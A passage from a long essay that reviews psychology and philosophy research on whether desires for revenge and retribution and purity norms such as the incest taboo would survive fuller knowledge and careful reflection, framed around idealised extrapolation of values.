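*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) came closer to offering people a secret revenge. In Zurich, 111 young men each played 54 games for real money, against different anonymous partners. In each game, the player and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third person, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money. The trustee then decided whether to return none of it, a quarter or a half to one of the two, while a computer decided for the other. The player then got five more francs and could spend any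 part of it to punish the trustee, who lost 20 centimes for every 10 the player spent.

In "open" games, the trustee would receive a letter telling him about the punishment, but in "hidden" games he would never find out. He couldn't work it out from his final earnings because he didn't know how much money he had started with. The players had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this.

They still punished in the hidden games, where they spent more to punish trustees who had returned nothing than fair ones. They also spent more when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when a computer had made that choice for him, so they weren't just evening out the earnings or taking away a stranger's lucky gain. They did this even when the trustee had cheated only the bystander, though they spent less. But open punishment was more common and heavier than hidden punishment, so they also cared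 whether the trustee knew he had been punished.

This is the best evidence that the wish to punish isn't just a wish for safety, though the players may have punished out of habit. In everyday life offenders usually notice punishment, so someone who has learned to retaliate may keep doing so where it achieves nothing. The quiz and the unlimited time for each decision make it less likely that the players simply overlooked this, but they don't show that the players would endorse their choices after thinking about them for a week.

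The players' accounts make this harder to judge. They rated retribution at 1.75 out of 5 as a motive and deterrence at 3.06, and their ratings for retribution were unrelated to how much they punished in secret. Some may have been hiding an embarrassing motive, and others may not have known they had it. In Arbital's example, a campaigner against green shoes gives up his campaign after reading a printout of his emotions. We don't know how many of the players would give up punishing after reading a printout of theirs.

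People may punish because they want the offender to understand that he did wrong, which is one plausible deeper value behind revenge. The 2022 editorial describes an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues that varied whether an offender understood his wrongdoing and whether he suffered from his punishment. People preferred a lighter sentence for an offender who understood, however much he had suffered. They wanted a harsher one for an offender who didn't understand, especially if he had suffered little. If avengers want this understanding, Tomas might settle for a sincere confession. But a trustee who never learns of his punishment can't understand anything from it, so this value can't explain all secret punishment.

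### Would knowing more weaken it?

People who support the death penalty often say that it deters murder. When Ellsworth and Ross studied such people in 1983, evidence against deterrence didn't change their attitude to executions, according to Carlsmith and colleagues. Tomas gave up some of his wish for revenge when he learned how feuds go on, but only because he had been relying on revenge to protect his sons.

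A belief in free will might matter more. Shaw and Blakey, who study how such beliefs relate to sentencing, say that retributive punishment requires free will and moral responsibility. *Crime and punishment*, an online essay that favours punishing only for useful ends, claims that people seem less responsible for their actions as we learn more psychology and neuroscience. On that view, people who understood the brain would stop thinking that anyone deserves to suffer.

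Shariff and colleagues (2014) reported in *Free Will and Punishment* that people who believed less in free will were less retributive, though no less willing to punish for useful purposes. Students who read a passage arguing against free will recommended a shorter sentence for a killer than students who read a neutral text, and a course in neuroscience had a similar effect.

Other researchers then failed to find the effect. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2017), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, tried several ways of undermining people's general belief in free will, and none changed how people blamed or punished. Their judgements did change depending on whether the particular offender seemed able to choose. In a 2021 study, Genschow and colleagues gave professional judges texts arguing against free will. The judges believed in free will less afterwards but recommended the same sentences.

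Genschow and a larger group then pooled well over a hundred experiments, many unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. Texts arguing against free will weakened belief in it only slightly. After allowing for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the group found little evidence that the texts affected anything else.

These failures count against the idea that a little neuroscience is enough to change what people want. They don't show what a person would want after becoming fully convinced that nobody has free will, because a short text that barely changes a belief is a poor test of that. The work on particular offenders suggests one reason a little neuroscience isn't enough, which is that people may hold an offender responsible without thinking he was free from all causes. They excuse the man with the tumour because it took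 away his control. Tomas's neighbour had no tumour, and Tomas may not see why ordinary brain activity should excuse him.

Avengers might also not know how revenge feels afterwards. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) set up a game in which a group earned the most if everyone contributed. One player urged the others to contribute and then kept his own money. Some participants could punish him and others couldn't. People expected that punishing him would make them feel better, but the punishers felt worse than those who never had the chance. They also kept thinking about him, while the others had mostly stopped.

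Someone who wants revenge for relief should want it less after learning this, just as Fred would stop asking for box A. But it gives no reason to change course to someone who thinks the neighbour deserves to suffer. People go to funerals that make them miserable because they think they owe it to the dead. A laboratory grudge over a small sum may also fade in ten minutes if nobody acts on it, while a grudge over a murder is much less likely to.

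Revenge doesn't always disappoint. The 2022 editorial cites two earlier studies in which punishers were more satisfied if the punishment had an effect on the offender. Princeton University announced one of them under the headline *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014). Someone who knew this might therefore still want revenge, but of a kind that the offender would understand.

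### What revenge evolved to do

In *Cognitive Systems for Revenge and Forgiveness* (2013), McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue that natural selection gave people a desire for revenge because revenge deterred harm. Ancestors who reliably hit back gave their enemies, and anyone watching, a reason to leave them alone. The paper argues that forgiveness evolved too, because revenge can destroy valuable relationships. People tend to forgive when the relationship is worth keeping and the offender seems unlikely to repeat the harm. Petersen (2012) similarly complains that evolutionary work on crime has neglected responses to exploitation other than punishment.

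If this account is right, it explains why people want revenge, but it doesn't follow that they want it in order to deter anyone. The desire for sex evolved because it led to children, but people who use contraception aren't confused about what they want. Tomas may never have thought about deterrence, and he may want revenge just as much after hearing that it benefited his ancestors.

Deterrence may even work better if the avenger isn't thinking about it. Revenge is dangerous and won't bring back a man's murdered brother, so a man who weighed the risks each time would often let the matter drop. His enemies could count on that, so they have more to fear from someone who wants revenge whatever the risk. The economist Robert Frank made a general argument of this sort in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). If he was right, selection for deterrence would tend to produce people who value revenge for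 its own sake.

Punishment may have functions other than deterrence. Crockett and colleagues note that in most models of how punishment evolved, it works by leaving uncooperative individuals with fewer descendants. Those individuals don't have to learn from the punishment or even know that it happened.

In a law review article, Walker Wilson classes retribution as a bias. That is fair if the aim of punishment is to reduce crime, because wanting offenders to get what they deserve can then lead people to choose less effective sentences. But calling retribution a bias assumes that people have no separate aim of giving offenders what they deserve, which is the point in dispute. An evolutionary explanation of retribution can't settle this alone, since desires that nobody objects to also evolved.

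A judge could still use the story to question Tomas. Suppose the police in his district became so effective that nobody would dare attack his family, whether or not he took revenge. If Tomas then lost interest in revenge, deterrence was his own reason for wanting it, as well as the reason his ancestors had the desire, but if he still wanted revenge, deterrence was not his reason.

### Philosophers who have thought about it for years

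Nobody has lived through a full extrapolation, but philosophers of punishment have spent careers considering the arguments for and against retribution, and they still disagree about whether it is justified. *Retribution and Reform* (Flanders, 2010) describes a "retributivist revival" over the previous twenty years, with increasingly sophisticated theories defending retribution.

In *Placing Blame* (1997), the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends retributivism, the view that an offender's deserving punishment is enough to justify it. He argues from cases. In one, a brutal rapist is no longer dangerous, and the state could fake his punishment well enough to deter everyone else. Most people still feel that he ought to actually be punished, and Moore concludes that they must be retributivists.

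Moore takes seriously Nietzsche's suspicion that the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer comes from resentment, fear and a taste for cruelty. He replies by asking us to imagine having committed a terrible crime. He argues that we would feel guilty and think we deserved to suffer, and that neither envy nor sadism could explain this judgement against ourselves. Moore thinks it would be condescending to hold others to a lower standard. A critic might answer that guilt usually makes people want to apologise and repair the damage, and that the wish to suffer for one's own crime could come from the same upbringing as the wish to see others suffer for theirs.

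In *Brute Retributivism* (2013), Shaun Nichols argues that the norm that wrongdoers should be punished is basic in ordinary thought, meaning that people don't infer it from a theory of free will or from any other norm. This would explain why Aharoni and Fridlund's participants ran out of reasons, and it fits the weak effect of arguments against free will. It is also compatible with the tumour case, because people can check whether someone counts as a wrongdoer before they apply a basic norm. If Nichols is right, there is no false premise to correct. Readers who would drop the norm because nothing supports it might find it just as hard to say what supports the norm against hurting innocent people.

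In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson observed that we resent an injury when it expresses ill will or indifference towards us. We stop resenting it if the person didn't know what they were doing, or if they are a small child or severely deranged. He argued that a theory that everything has a cause couldn't have the same effect, because it doesn't show that everyone is ignorant or deranged. He also thought that resentment belongs with gratitude, forgiveness and love, and that we couldn't give up the whole set and still have ordinary human relationships.

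Strawson thought that a readiness to accept the offender's suffering belongs with attitudes like resentment. But someone could agree with him about resentment and still refuse to make the offender suffer. Tomas might resent his neighbour for the rest of his life, refuse to speak to him and demand an apology, while thinking that hurting him would do no good.

Gregg Caruso rejects desert altogether. He argues that our actions ultimately result from factors beyond our control, so nobody deserves to suffer for them. He thinks the state should confine dangerous people for roughly the reason it quarantines carriers of a disease, and restrict them no more than safety requires. He defends his book *Rejecting Retributivism* against two critics in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*. Pereboom (2021) takes a similar position in *Crime Protection and Compassion*.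 He wants society to balance compassion for the offender with the emotions that motivate protection, and he adds that brain and genetic research gives further reason to doubt that some common types of criminal are to blame.

More information might resolve part of this disagreement. If desert requires a sort of control that nobody has, a fully informed Moore would know this and have to change his mind. But Strawson and Nichols deny that our practice of blaming people depends on such control. Caruso's conclusion also depends on the moral premise that it is unfair to make people suffer for what is ultimately their bad luck. Someone could accept everything he says about causes and still reject that premise. So some disagreement might remain, and we can't assume that the retributivists would be the ones to change their minds.

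### Revenge, retribution and cruelty

Revenge adds something personal to retribution, and Crockett and colleagues found slight evidence of this. Players' secret punishments were heavier when the trustee had cheated them than when he had cheated the bystander, which suggests that personal injury strengthens the wish to hurt the offender. But the victims had lost only a few francs, and they couldn't have anyone else punish the trustee. A court could give Tomas that choice by offering to imprison his neighbour for life. If he accepted, he would have wanted retribution, or perhaps safety. If he still insisted on punishing the neighbour himself, he would value revenge as such. The studies on sentencing provide almost no evidence of how many people share that value.

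Revenge also depends on more beliefs than a court's sentence does. The avenger may be counting on relief afterwards, or on his enemies backing down, and he can be wrong about both. We should therefore expect knowledge to weaken more wishes for revenge than for retribution, though nobody has measured the difference.

There is better evidence that people value retribution in its own right, at least in the Western samples, but the retribution they value is milder than critics often suppose. Carlsmith and colleagues point out that proportional punishment requires the worst penalty for the worst crime but doesn't determine how severe that penalty must be, so a retributivist can oppose the death penalty. The 2022 editorial adds that punishment can restore people's sense of justice even when the offender doesn't suffer. A norm of deserved punishment could survive extrapolation and still allow short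 sentences in decent prisons.

Cruelty, meaning wanting someone to suffer whether or not they deserve it, is a different motive, and most of these experiments didn't test for it. Crockett and colleagues saw a few players punish trustees who had returned half the money, the fairest choice available. These players spent no more on punishment when the trustee would find out, so they seemed to want to do harm rather than send a message. There were too few of them to show whether such a wish would survive reflection.

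Much cruel treatment may still come from retribution. Writing in Nieman Watchdog in 2008, Kevin Carlsmith asked why so many Americans supported harsh interrogation when experts thought it produced little reliable information. He answered that they wanted to punish the prisoners. *The Fine Line Between Interrogation and Retribution* (Carlsmith and Sood, 2009) tested this and found that people's support for harsh methods depended on how bad they thought the prisoner was, not on how well they thought the methods worked. Learning that torture doesn't produce information should change the minds of people who support it for that purpose, but it gives people who think the prisoner deserves it no reason to stop supporting it.

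## Testing purity norms

Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues wrote a story about incest in which nobody comes to any harm, and asked people whether what the siblings did was OK. In the story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are both college students, decide while on holiday together that it would be fun to have sex. They use two forms of contraception. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer.

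Most people say it was wrong and start looking for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the two will suffer for it, and the interviewer reminds them that nobody suffered. Many finish by saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called it moral dumbfounding when people stubbornly keep a moral judgement and are puzzled to find they have no reasons for it.

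One explanation is that people care about purity for its own sake, so learning that an act is harmless wouldn't change their minds. The other is that people condemn incest because they expect it to hurt someone, and given what they know about families, a few reassuring sentences don't convince them otherwise. Their purity norm would then be like Fred's request for box A, and better information might remove it.

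### Running out of reasons

The evidence for dumbfounding was thin for a long time. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a departmental report, described interviews with 31 University of Virginia undergraduates. At first 20% said that the siblings, Julie and Mark, had done nothing wrong. After the interviewer had argued against every objection, 32% said so, and the other 68% still condemned the siblings.

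According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the same students heard a story about cannibalism. The experimenters also invited them to drink juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to sign away their souls after death. The students objected strongly to both. In a later experiment, Haidt and Björklund occupied people's attention with a second task. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university course notes, quotes their finding that this left people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements or make them easier to persuade. People seem to need conscious reasoning only to defend the judgement, not to reach it. But a quick judgement can still depend on beliefs about harm, just as a driver who brakes for a child without reasoning about it does so because he believes that cars injure children.

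Running out of reasons is also poor evidence that a value is mistaken, as it was for the people who still wanted to punish when punishment achieved nothing. We would expect people to be dumbfounded whether they were defending a terminal value, a habit, or a sound belief they couldn't put into words.

### Did anyone believe the story?

The original interviewers had taken for granted that people believed what the story said. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) checked this by asking 24 students how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but they gave only 25 to the claim that sex wouldn't damage the relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

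Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. These 21 could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer recited a defence of the siblings, ending with the claim that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 who heard it changed their verdict, but they withdrew most of their reasons. Of the 21, 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. They looked confused and frowned, much like Haidt's students.

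But when the interviewer asked whether they could actually believe that the sex would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Seventeen of the students had withdrawn reasons while still expecting harm, and when the interviewer pointed out the conflict, all of them agreed that they shouldn't have. Most said that they had felt pressed, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. So the students had withdrawn reasons that they mostly still believed.

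Some had also chosen as a reason that the sex could have harmed the siblings, which the defence speech didn't answer. We condemn drunk drivers for much the same reason, even when they get home safely. In a 2019 paper on dumbfounding, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people judged such acts more harshly the more likely they thought harm had been, even though none had occurred.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues counted a student as dumbfounded only if the student believed that the siblings were unharmed, accepted that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone, and condemned the siblings anyway. They surveyed 53 students in sessions weeks apart, so that the students were less likely to adjust one answer to fit another. Fourteen held both beliefs, and four of those had said that the sex was not OK. In interviews, one of the four explained that he had only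 been reporting what society thinks, and two others noticed the inconsistency and changed an answer, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

This result is strong evidence against dumbfounding but much weaker evidence against purity. The test excluded the 42% of students who thought that breaking an established moral norm for fun is inherently wrong even if nobody is harmed. These students weren't dumbfounded, because they had a reason, but it is the reason that someone who valued purity for its own sake would give. Better evidence for the hopeful view comes from what they said when the researchers asked why such acts are inherently wrong. About 71% of the answers appealed to bad consequences for people in general. Most of these students may therefore have valued the norm for its consequences, though students who have to give a further reason may just choose one that sounds respectable.

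People may also infer that an act is harmful because they judge it to be wrong. Gray, Schein and Ward (2014), in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, presented people with supposedly victimless acts, such as having sex with a corpse. People tended to see victims in these acts, and saw more victims when they had to answer quickly, so they don't seem to have invented them through slow rationalisation. Gray and colleagues think that the mind automatically pairs a wrongdoer with someone who suffers. Royzman and colleagues accept that their students may have expected harm because they disapproved of the act, but argue that the expectation was sincere.

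The direction of causation matters a great deal for extrapolation, though. If people disapprove because they expect harm, correcting that expectation should remove the disapproval. But if they expect harm because they disapprove, someone who learns that nobody was hurt may just look for another victim. Suppose that Julie and Mark die in old age and a cousin finds their diaries, which show that they stayed close, each married happily and never regretted that night. If the cousin had only worried about harm, he would have no objection left. If he thought they had been reckless, he might say that they were lucky. To test whether risk explains his objection, we would have to suppose that they had somehow known beforehand that nothing could go wrong. If he still thought that they had defiled something, his purity norm wouldn't depend on harm or the risk of harm.

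Nobody has run that experiment, and the nearest data are weak. In interviews by Royzman and colleagues, eight students could believe that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed, and six of those eight didn't condemn the siblings for having sex. But those six may have found this easier to believe because they didn't mind the sex.

Later researchers found more dumbfounding than Royzman, who identified one dumbfounded student, but less than Haidt, who reported a rate of 68%. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) pointed out that nobody had directly replicated the original study or put it through peer review. In two of their own studies, 20% and 16% of people admitted to having no reasons. The figures rise to 32% and 24% if we also count people who only repeated that the act was wrong. The rate also depended on whether people spoke to an interviewer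 or used a computer.

A large part of the dispute is whether people who merely repeat that incest is wrong have reasons for thinking so. Haidt's group took such statements as a sign that they don't. When Royzman's interviewers asked for more, all six students who had said such things explained that the act broke a moral rule. McHugh's group later tested whether people who endorse a principle about harm would offer it without prompting and apply it to other risky activities. Many didn't, which suggests that the principle wasn't what had led them to condemn the siblings.

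People outside the laboratory can also condemn incest without discussing reasons. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Scottish parliamentary committee considered a petition in 2016 to legalise incest between consenting adults. The committee unanimously rejected it in less than a minute, saying there was no public interest in pursuing it, and didn't address the petitioner's arguments.

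### Students are unusual

American undergraduates are a poor group in which to look for people who value purity for its own sake. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed a wider range of people. The 360 participants came from Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the richer south and Recife in the poorer north-east. Half were adults and half were children aged 10 to 12, with equal numbers of richer and poorer people in each half. The richer adults were all university students.

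Adults heard five stories about private acts that hurt nobody. In one, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. In a third, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. The other two are about disrespect. A woman cuts up her old flag and cleans the bathroom with the pieces, and a son breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave.

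After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. Finally, they described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether either country's custom was bad. Anyone who said yes was treating the act as wrong everywhere, like theft or murder, rather than as a breach of local manners.

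The table below includes only cases in which the person said the act was harmless but would bother them. The figures are averages across the five stories.

| City | Poorer adults: wrong everywhere | University students: wrong everywhere | Poorer adults: stop or punish | University students: stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 76% | 33% | 65% | 47% |
| Porto Alegre | 79% | 28% | 60% | 41% |
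| Philadelphia | 60% | 10% | 78% | 16% |

Class mattered more than country to people's judgements. The Philadelphia students agreed more with Brazilian students than with poorer Philadelphians. They said the acts would bother them almost as often as poorer Philadelphians did (65% of cases, against 73%), but they didn't think that being bothered entitled them to condemn anyone.

In the permissive groups, people's judgements about whether an act was wrong everywhere matched their answers about harm in 66% of cases and their answers about being bothered in 55%. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, these judgements matched answers about harm in 56% of cases and answers about being bothered in 70%.

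This is the best evidence here that some people condemn such acts for reasons other than harm, but it has weaknesses. Each group had only 30 people, the researchers recruited them in different ways, and the groups differed in religion and sometimes race as well as income. The evidence that people saw no harm comes mostly from each person's answer to one direct question, and Royzman's students have since shown that such an answer may reveal little. Only 12% of the adults' explanations explicitly mentioned purity concerns such as disgust, sin, human dignity or the natural order, and these were the most common type of explanation only for the chicken story.

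The students had more education and condemned less, but upbringing seems a better explanation than information. The richer Philadelphia children were already permissive at 10 to 12, before they could have learned much science or philosophy, so the students' answers may not show what other people would think if they knew more. The adults were more permissive than the children overall, which fits the idea that people outgrow some purity norms, but it doesn't show whether they had corrected a mistake or adopted the manners of their class. Separate studies test whether reflective people condemn purity violations less.

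Even an honest answer that nobody is hurt depends on what the person thinks can be hurt. In a 1987 study by Richard Shweder and colleagues, people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar said it was seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish. To Americans this looked like an arbitrary rule about food. Elliot Turiel and colleagues replied that the townspeople believed fish excites sexual desire, and that a widow who ate it would act on that desire and offend her dead husband's spirit. If so, they were condemning an injury to a husband, which Americans would condemn too.

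The widow's case fits the hopeful view almost perfectly. If fish has no effect on desire and the dead have no feelings, a person who knew this would lose that reason for the rule but would still value loyalty to a husband. But the townspeople might think that a widow ought to live austerely whatever her husband's spirit feels, and then the rule could survive in a new form. To find out, we would have to ask them whether a widow may eat a fish that has no effect on desire.

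Purity norms are hard to test partly because researchers use "purity" for very different things. Gray, DiMaggio, Schein and Kachanoff reviewed the research in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* and counted about nine meanings, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that these mainly share the absence of obvious harm to another person, and that purity is therefore not a distinct basis for moral judgement. Even if they are right, each of the nine might not reduce to harm. A monk's chastity and a student's dislike of chicken sex might be different values, and one might survive when the other doesn't, so a judge should test a particular norm rather than purity in general.

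### Is it only disgust?

Purity norms would be good candidates for removal if they were only disgust attached to the wrong objects. Some early experiments seemed to support the idea that they are. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and found that they judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained that word. A few disapproved of a student who was only choosing topics for discussion. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues reported harsher judgements from people who smelled a foul spray or sat at a filthy desk, though in some of the experiments only those who paid close attention to their bodies showed the effect. In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported harsher judgements from people who had drunk something bitter.

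Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made judgements harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small effect. It vanished when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The effect had looked strongest for tastes and smells, but Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) found no reliable effect in 11 repetitions of the bitter-drink experiment, which had 1,137 participants in total, compared with 57 in the original.

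These experiments used disgust from an unrelated source, such as a smell in the room. Their failure shows that a passing feeling of disgust doesn't spread easily to whatever a person is judging, but disgust at the act itself could still matter. Royzman and colleagues measured this second kind of disgust by asking students how much the story of Julie and Mark made them gag, feel sick or lose their appetite. More disgusted students were more likely to condemn the siblings. Once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive, disgust no longer significantly predicted condemnation. The study had only 53 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

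Disgust can also be a good reason for some choices. Haidt's group treated a student who refused the cockroach juice as dumbfounded, because the cockroach was sterile. Royzman and colleagues reply that drinking it would be unpleasant, and that nobody has to explain why they prefer to avoid something unpleasant. The student is mistaken only if he thinks the juice will make him ill. He would need a further reason to say that other people mustn't drink it.

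### If nobody could catch a disease

Disgust probably evolved at least partly to keep people away from infection, and some researchers think purity norms also do this. Van Leeuwen, Park, Koenig and Graham (2012) compared countries and found that people cared more about purity, loyalty and authority where infectious disease had historically been common, though present levels of disease didn't predict this. Tybur and colleagues (2016) surveyed 11,501 people in 30 countries. People who were more easily disgusted by signs of infection tended to be more traditional, meaning more attached to their own group's norms. This kind of disgust was less strongly connected with wanting some groups to dominate others.

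These are correlations, and countries with a lot of disease differ from others in many ways. If the historical finding is right, however, it suggests that purity norms won't necessarily fade along with infection, because a community can go on teaching them long after the danger has passed.

If medicine abolished infectious disease and everyone knew it, a woman who refused to share cups with people of another caste because she thought they carried disease would no longer have that reason. If she then began to share cups, that would show she had cared about safety. Her brother might know that the cups were clean but still recoil, much as people refuse juice from a glass that held a sterilized cockroach. If he were ashamed of recoiling, his wish to treat people as equals could overrule his disgust. A temple priest who keeps certain vessels apart for a god never gave disease as his reason, so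 the news wouldn't bear on his practice.

Growing up in a world without disease would change people more than learning that disease had gone. Children there might never develop much disgust, and their descendants might find the priest's vessels merely quaint. Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolation includes having "grown up farther together", so a defender of CEV might count such an upbringing as part of extrapolation. But the priest could raise Rosati's objection that people who never learned to feel what he feels are too unlike him for their judgement to count as an improved version of his own.

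### Should we trust repugnance?

Shweder thought many Western researchers had missed this priest's morality because they looked only for harm, rights and justice. He called those concerns the ethics of autonomy, in which a person is someone with preferences and society protects their freedom to choose. In the ethics of community, a person holds a role, such as daughter or elder, and owes the duties that come with it. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who tries to avoid pollution and become pure. Acts that degrade this spiritual nature are wrong even if they harm nobody. Examples from Haidt and colleagues include Hindu pollution rules and the Old Testament's taboos on food, sex and menstruation.

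Shweder's account helps explain what people who live by purity norms think they are doing, but it can't show that the norms would survive if those people knew more. If there are no spirits and nothing can pollute a soul, some of the beliefs behind the ethics of divinity are false, and the same difficulty arises as with Goetz's religious opponents of gay marriage. Even so, an atheist can reject the idea of a soul and still feel that some ways of living are degrading.

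Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, defended such feelings without relying on any particular religion. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), he argued for a ban on human cloning. He conceded that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reasoning can't fully express. His examples include incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He thought that being unable to give a complete argument against these was no reason to doubt that they were horrible.

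If Kass is right, the dumbfounded student has noticed something real but can't put it into words. Kass's view is also a reason to distrust an extrapolation that calms people down. Removing someone's disgust before asking what they think of cannibalism could take away their evidence about it, just as removing Tomas's anger could decide in advance what he would think of revenge.

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied that disgust is unusually untrustworthy. She argues that it involves the thought of contamination, and that people recoil from slime, decay and bodily fluids partly because these remind them that they are animals and will die. They then project these properties onto other people. Dominant groups have described Jews, women, gay men and low-caste people as slimy, smelly or polluting, and have used the description to keep them down. Nussbaum prefers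 indignation as a basis for law because it involves the thought that someone has been wronged, and other people can check whether that is true.

The history Nussbaum describes is a serious problem for Kass, because people who found interracial marriage repugnant were just as sure that their repugnance was wise. Kass needs a way to tell wise repugnance from foolish repugnance, and any method he gives will consist of reasons that could justify the judgment without the repugnance. But anger and pity have bad records too, so a record of abuse can't be enough to disqualify an emotion. Nussbaum's case rests more on the claim that disgust misrepresents its object. That is plausible when a man thinks his neighbour's touch will contaminate him, but less clear when someone thinks, without feeling sick, that it is wrong to use a corpse as a prop at a party. Her argument is also mainly about what the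 law may forbid, so a person could agree with her about the law and still keep a strict purity norm for himself.

### Can other values replace purity?

*What is moral foundation theory good for?*, an online essay, tries to show that even purity's defenders rely on other values. It points out that Haidt tends to defend loyalty, authority and sanctity by saying that a decent society needs them, or that children suffer where marriage declines, which are arguments about harm. The essay suggests that if people justify purity by pointing to harm whenever someone asks why it matters, we should consider harm the more fundamental value. One commenter replies that no human society could function without shared ideas of the sacred. Another answers that this still defends the sacred as a useful tool.

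The argument works against someone who values purity for its effects, but Haidt's reasons for defending other people's norms needn't be the reasons those people have. An economist can explain that friendship makes workers more productive without implying that people make friends to be productive. The essay allows that a person could value purity inherently. Its author's preferred values have no further justification either. A harm-based moralist can answer one more question than a purity-based one, but also has no answer when asked why harm is bad.

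A more promising approach is to look for a widely shared value that condemns the same act as the purity norm. The wish not to desecrate corpses might become respect for the dead and for grieving relatives. Someone who feels that dumping waste in a river is defiling may care about the river. The family that ate its dog may seem to have betrayed a companion. In each case, the person could stop talking about impurity without losing what mattered to them, and people who have never worried about purity could understand the value that replaced it. Secular liberals also hold such values, under other names.

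Sometimes a purity norm survives under another name. When Haidt and colleagues sorted people's explanations, they put human dignity and the natural order in the same category as sin and disgust, because they took all of these to belong to the ethics of divinity. Someone who says that a man offends against human dignity by having sex with a chicken means that this is not the right way for a human being to live, not that anyone failed to respect the man's choices. Someone who understands dignity as the right to choose for oneself would use the same word to reach the opposite verdict. A judge who wants to replace purity with dignity should therefore check whether the new value gives the same answer about private, voluntary acts. Something has been lost if the answers differ, but if they match, purity may have survived in more respectable language.

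If a woman keeps her religion's food laws, someone might offer her health, respect for animals and solidarity with her community in their place. She may value all three, but she could get them from a good diet, a humane farm and a weekly dinner with friends, and she keeps the laws even when she is alone and nobody would know. She refuses the food because she believes that God has set it apart and that obeying makes an ordinary meal holy. She would say that the proposed replacements leave out her reason for following the laws. If she is wrong about God, that reason depends on a mistake, and she might lose it if she knew more. She would probably still experience this as losing something she had loved, rather than as discovering that she had only ever wanted health, respect for animals and solidarity.

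## Testing whether harder thinking changes moral judgement

Haidt and colleagues' university students condemned harmless acts far less often than poorer adults did, but the two groups had also grown up in different homes. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of thinking in several ways. Comparing people who usually think carefully with people who don't can show that careful thinkers hold different values, but not that thinking gave them those values. Experiments that hurry people, distract them or slow them down can show cause and effect, but only over seconds or minutes. A few researchers study training in moral argument. Such training can last for years, which makes it more like extrapolation, but the people who choose it may have been unusual to begin with.

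### Trick problems and kissing siblings

The usual measure of careful thinking is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who check their first answer tend to score higher, though the test also requires some arithmetic.

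In 2014, Gordon Pennycook and other psychologists asked people to judge acts such as sex between adult siblings and sex with a dead chicken. People who were more willing to think analytically judged the acts less wrong, even after the researchers allowed for politics, religion and general moral values. The researchers suggested that everyone begins by condemning the act, and careful thinkers then consider the details and judge it less harshly. But careful thinkers might also judge theft less harshly, in which case the finding would be weak evidence about purity.

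Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, tested whether careful thinkers are more lenient about everything or only about acts that don't hurt anyone. They gave the three problems to 572 American adults, who also read several short stories. In these, a man wears silk pyjamas to the office, a student sells fake concert tickets, and a man who is short of money finds a rich person's wallet and keeps the cash. People also read the story, adapted from Haidt's earlier study, about a brother and sister who kiss in secret. For comparison, one story was about someone who switches from banana muffins to blueberry ones. After each story, people imagined a country where everyone had agreed that such behaviour was OK, and said whether it would be wrong for someone who grew up there.

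About 84% said selling fake tickets would still be wrong in that country, compared with 64% for the kissing, 65% for the wallet theft, 20% for the pyjamas and 1% for the muffin. People who solved more of the problems were less likely to condemn the kissing and the pyjamas, but they condemned the fake tickets and the theft about as often as everyone else. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for age, sex, politics and how much attention people paid to their bodily feelings. The same was true of the kissing in a second study of 126 people, after allowing for years of schooling and attitudes to abortion and homosexuality.

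This is some of the best evidence for the selectivity claim that disliked values would disappear and approved ones would stay. Someone who thinks the kissing is wrong only where people disapprove of it now treats the norm as a local custom rather than a value in its own right. Their objection to fraud doesn't weaken in the same way.

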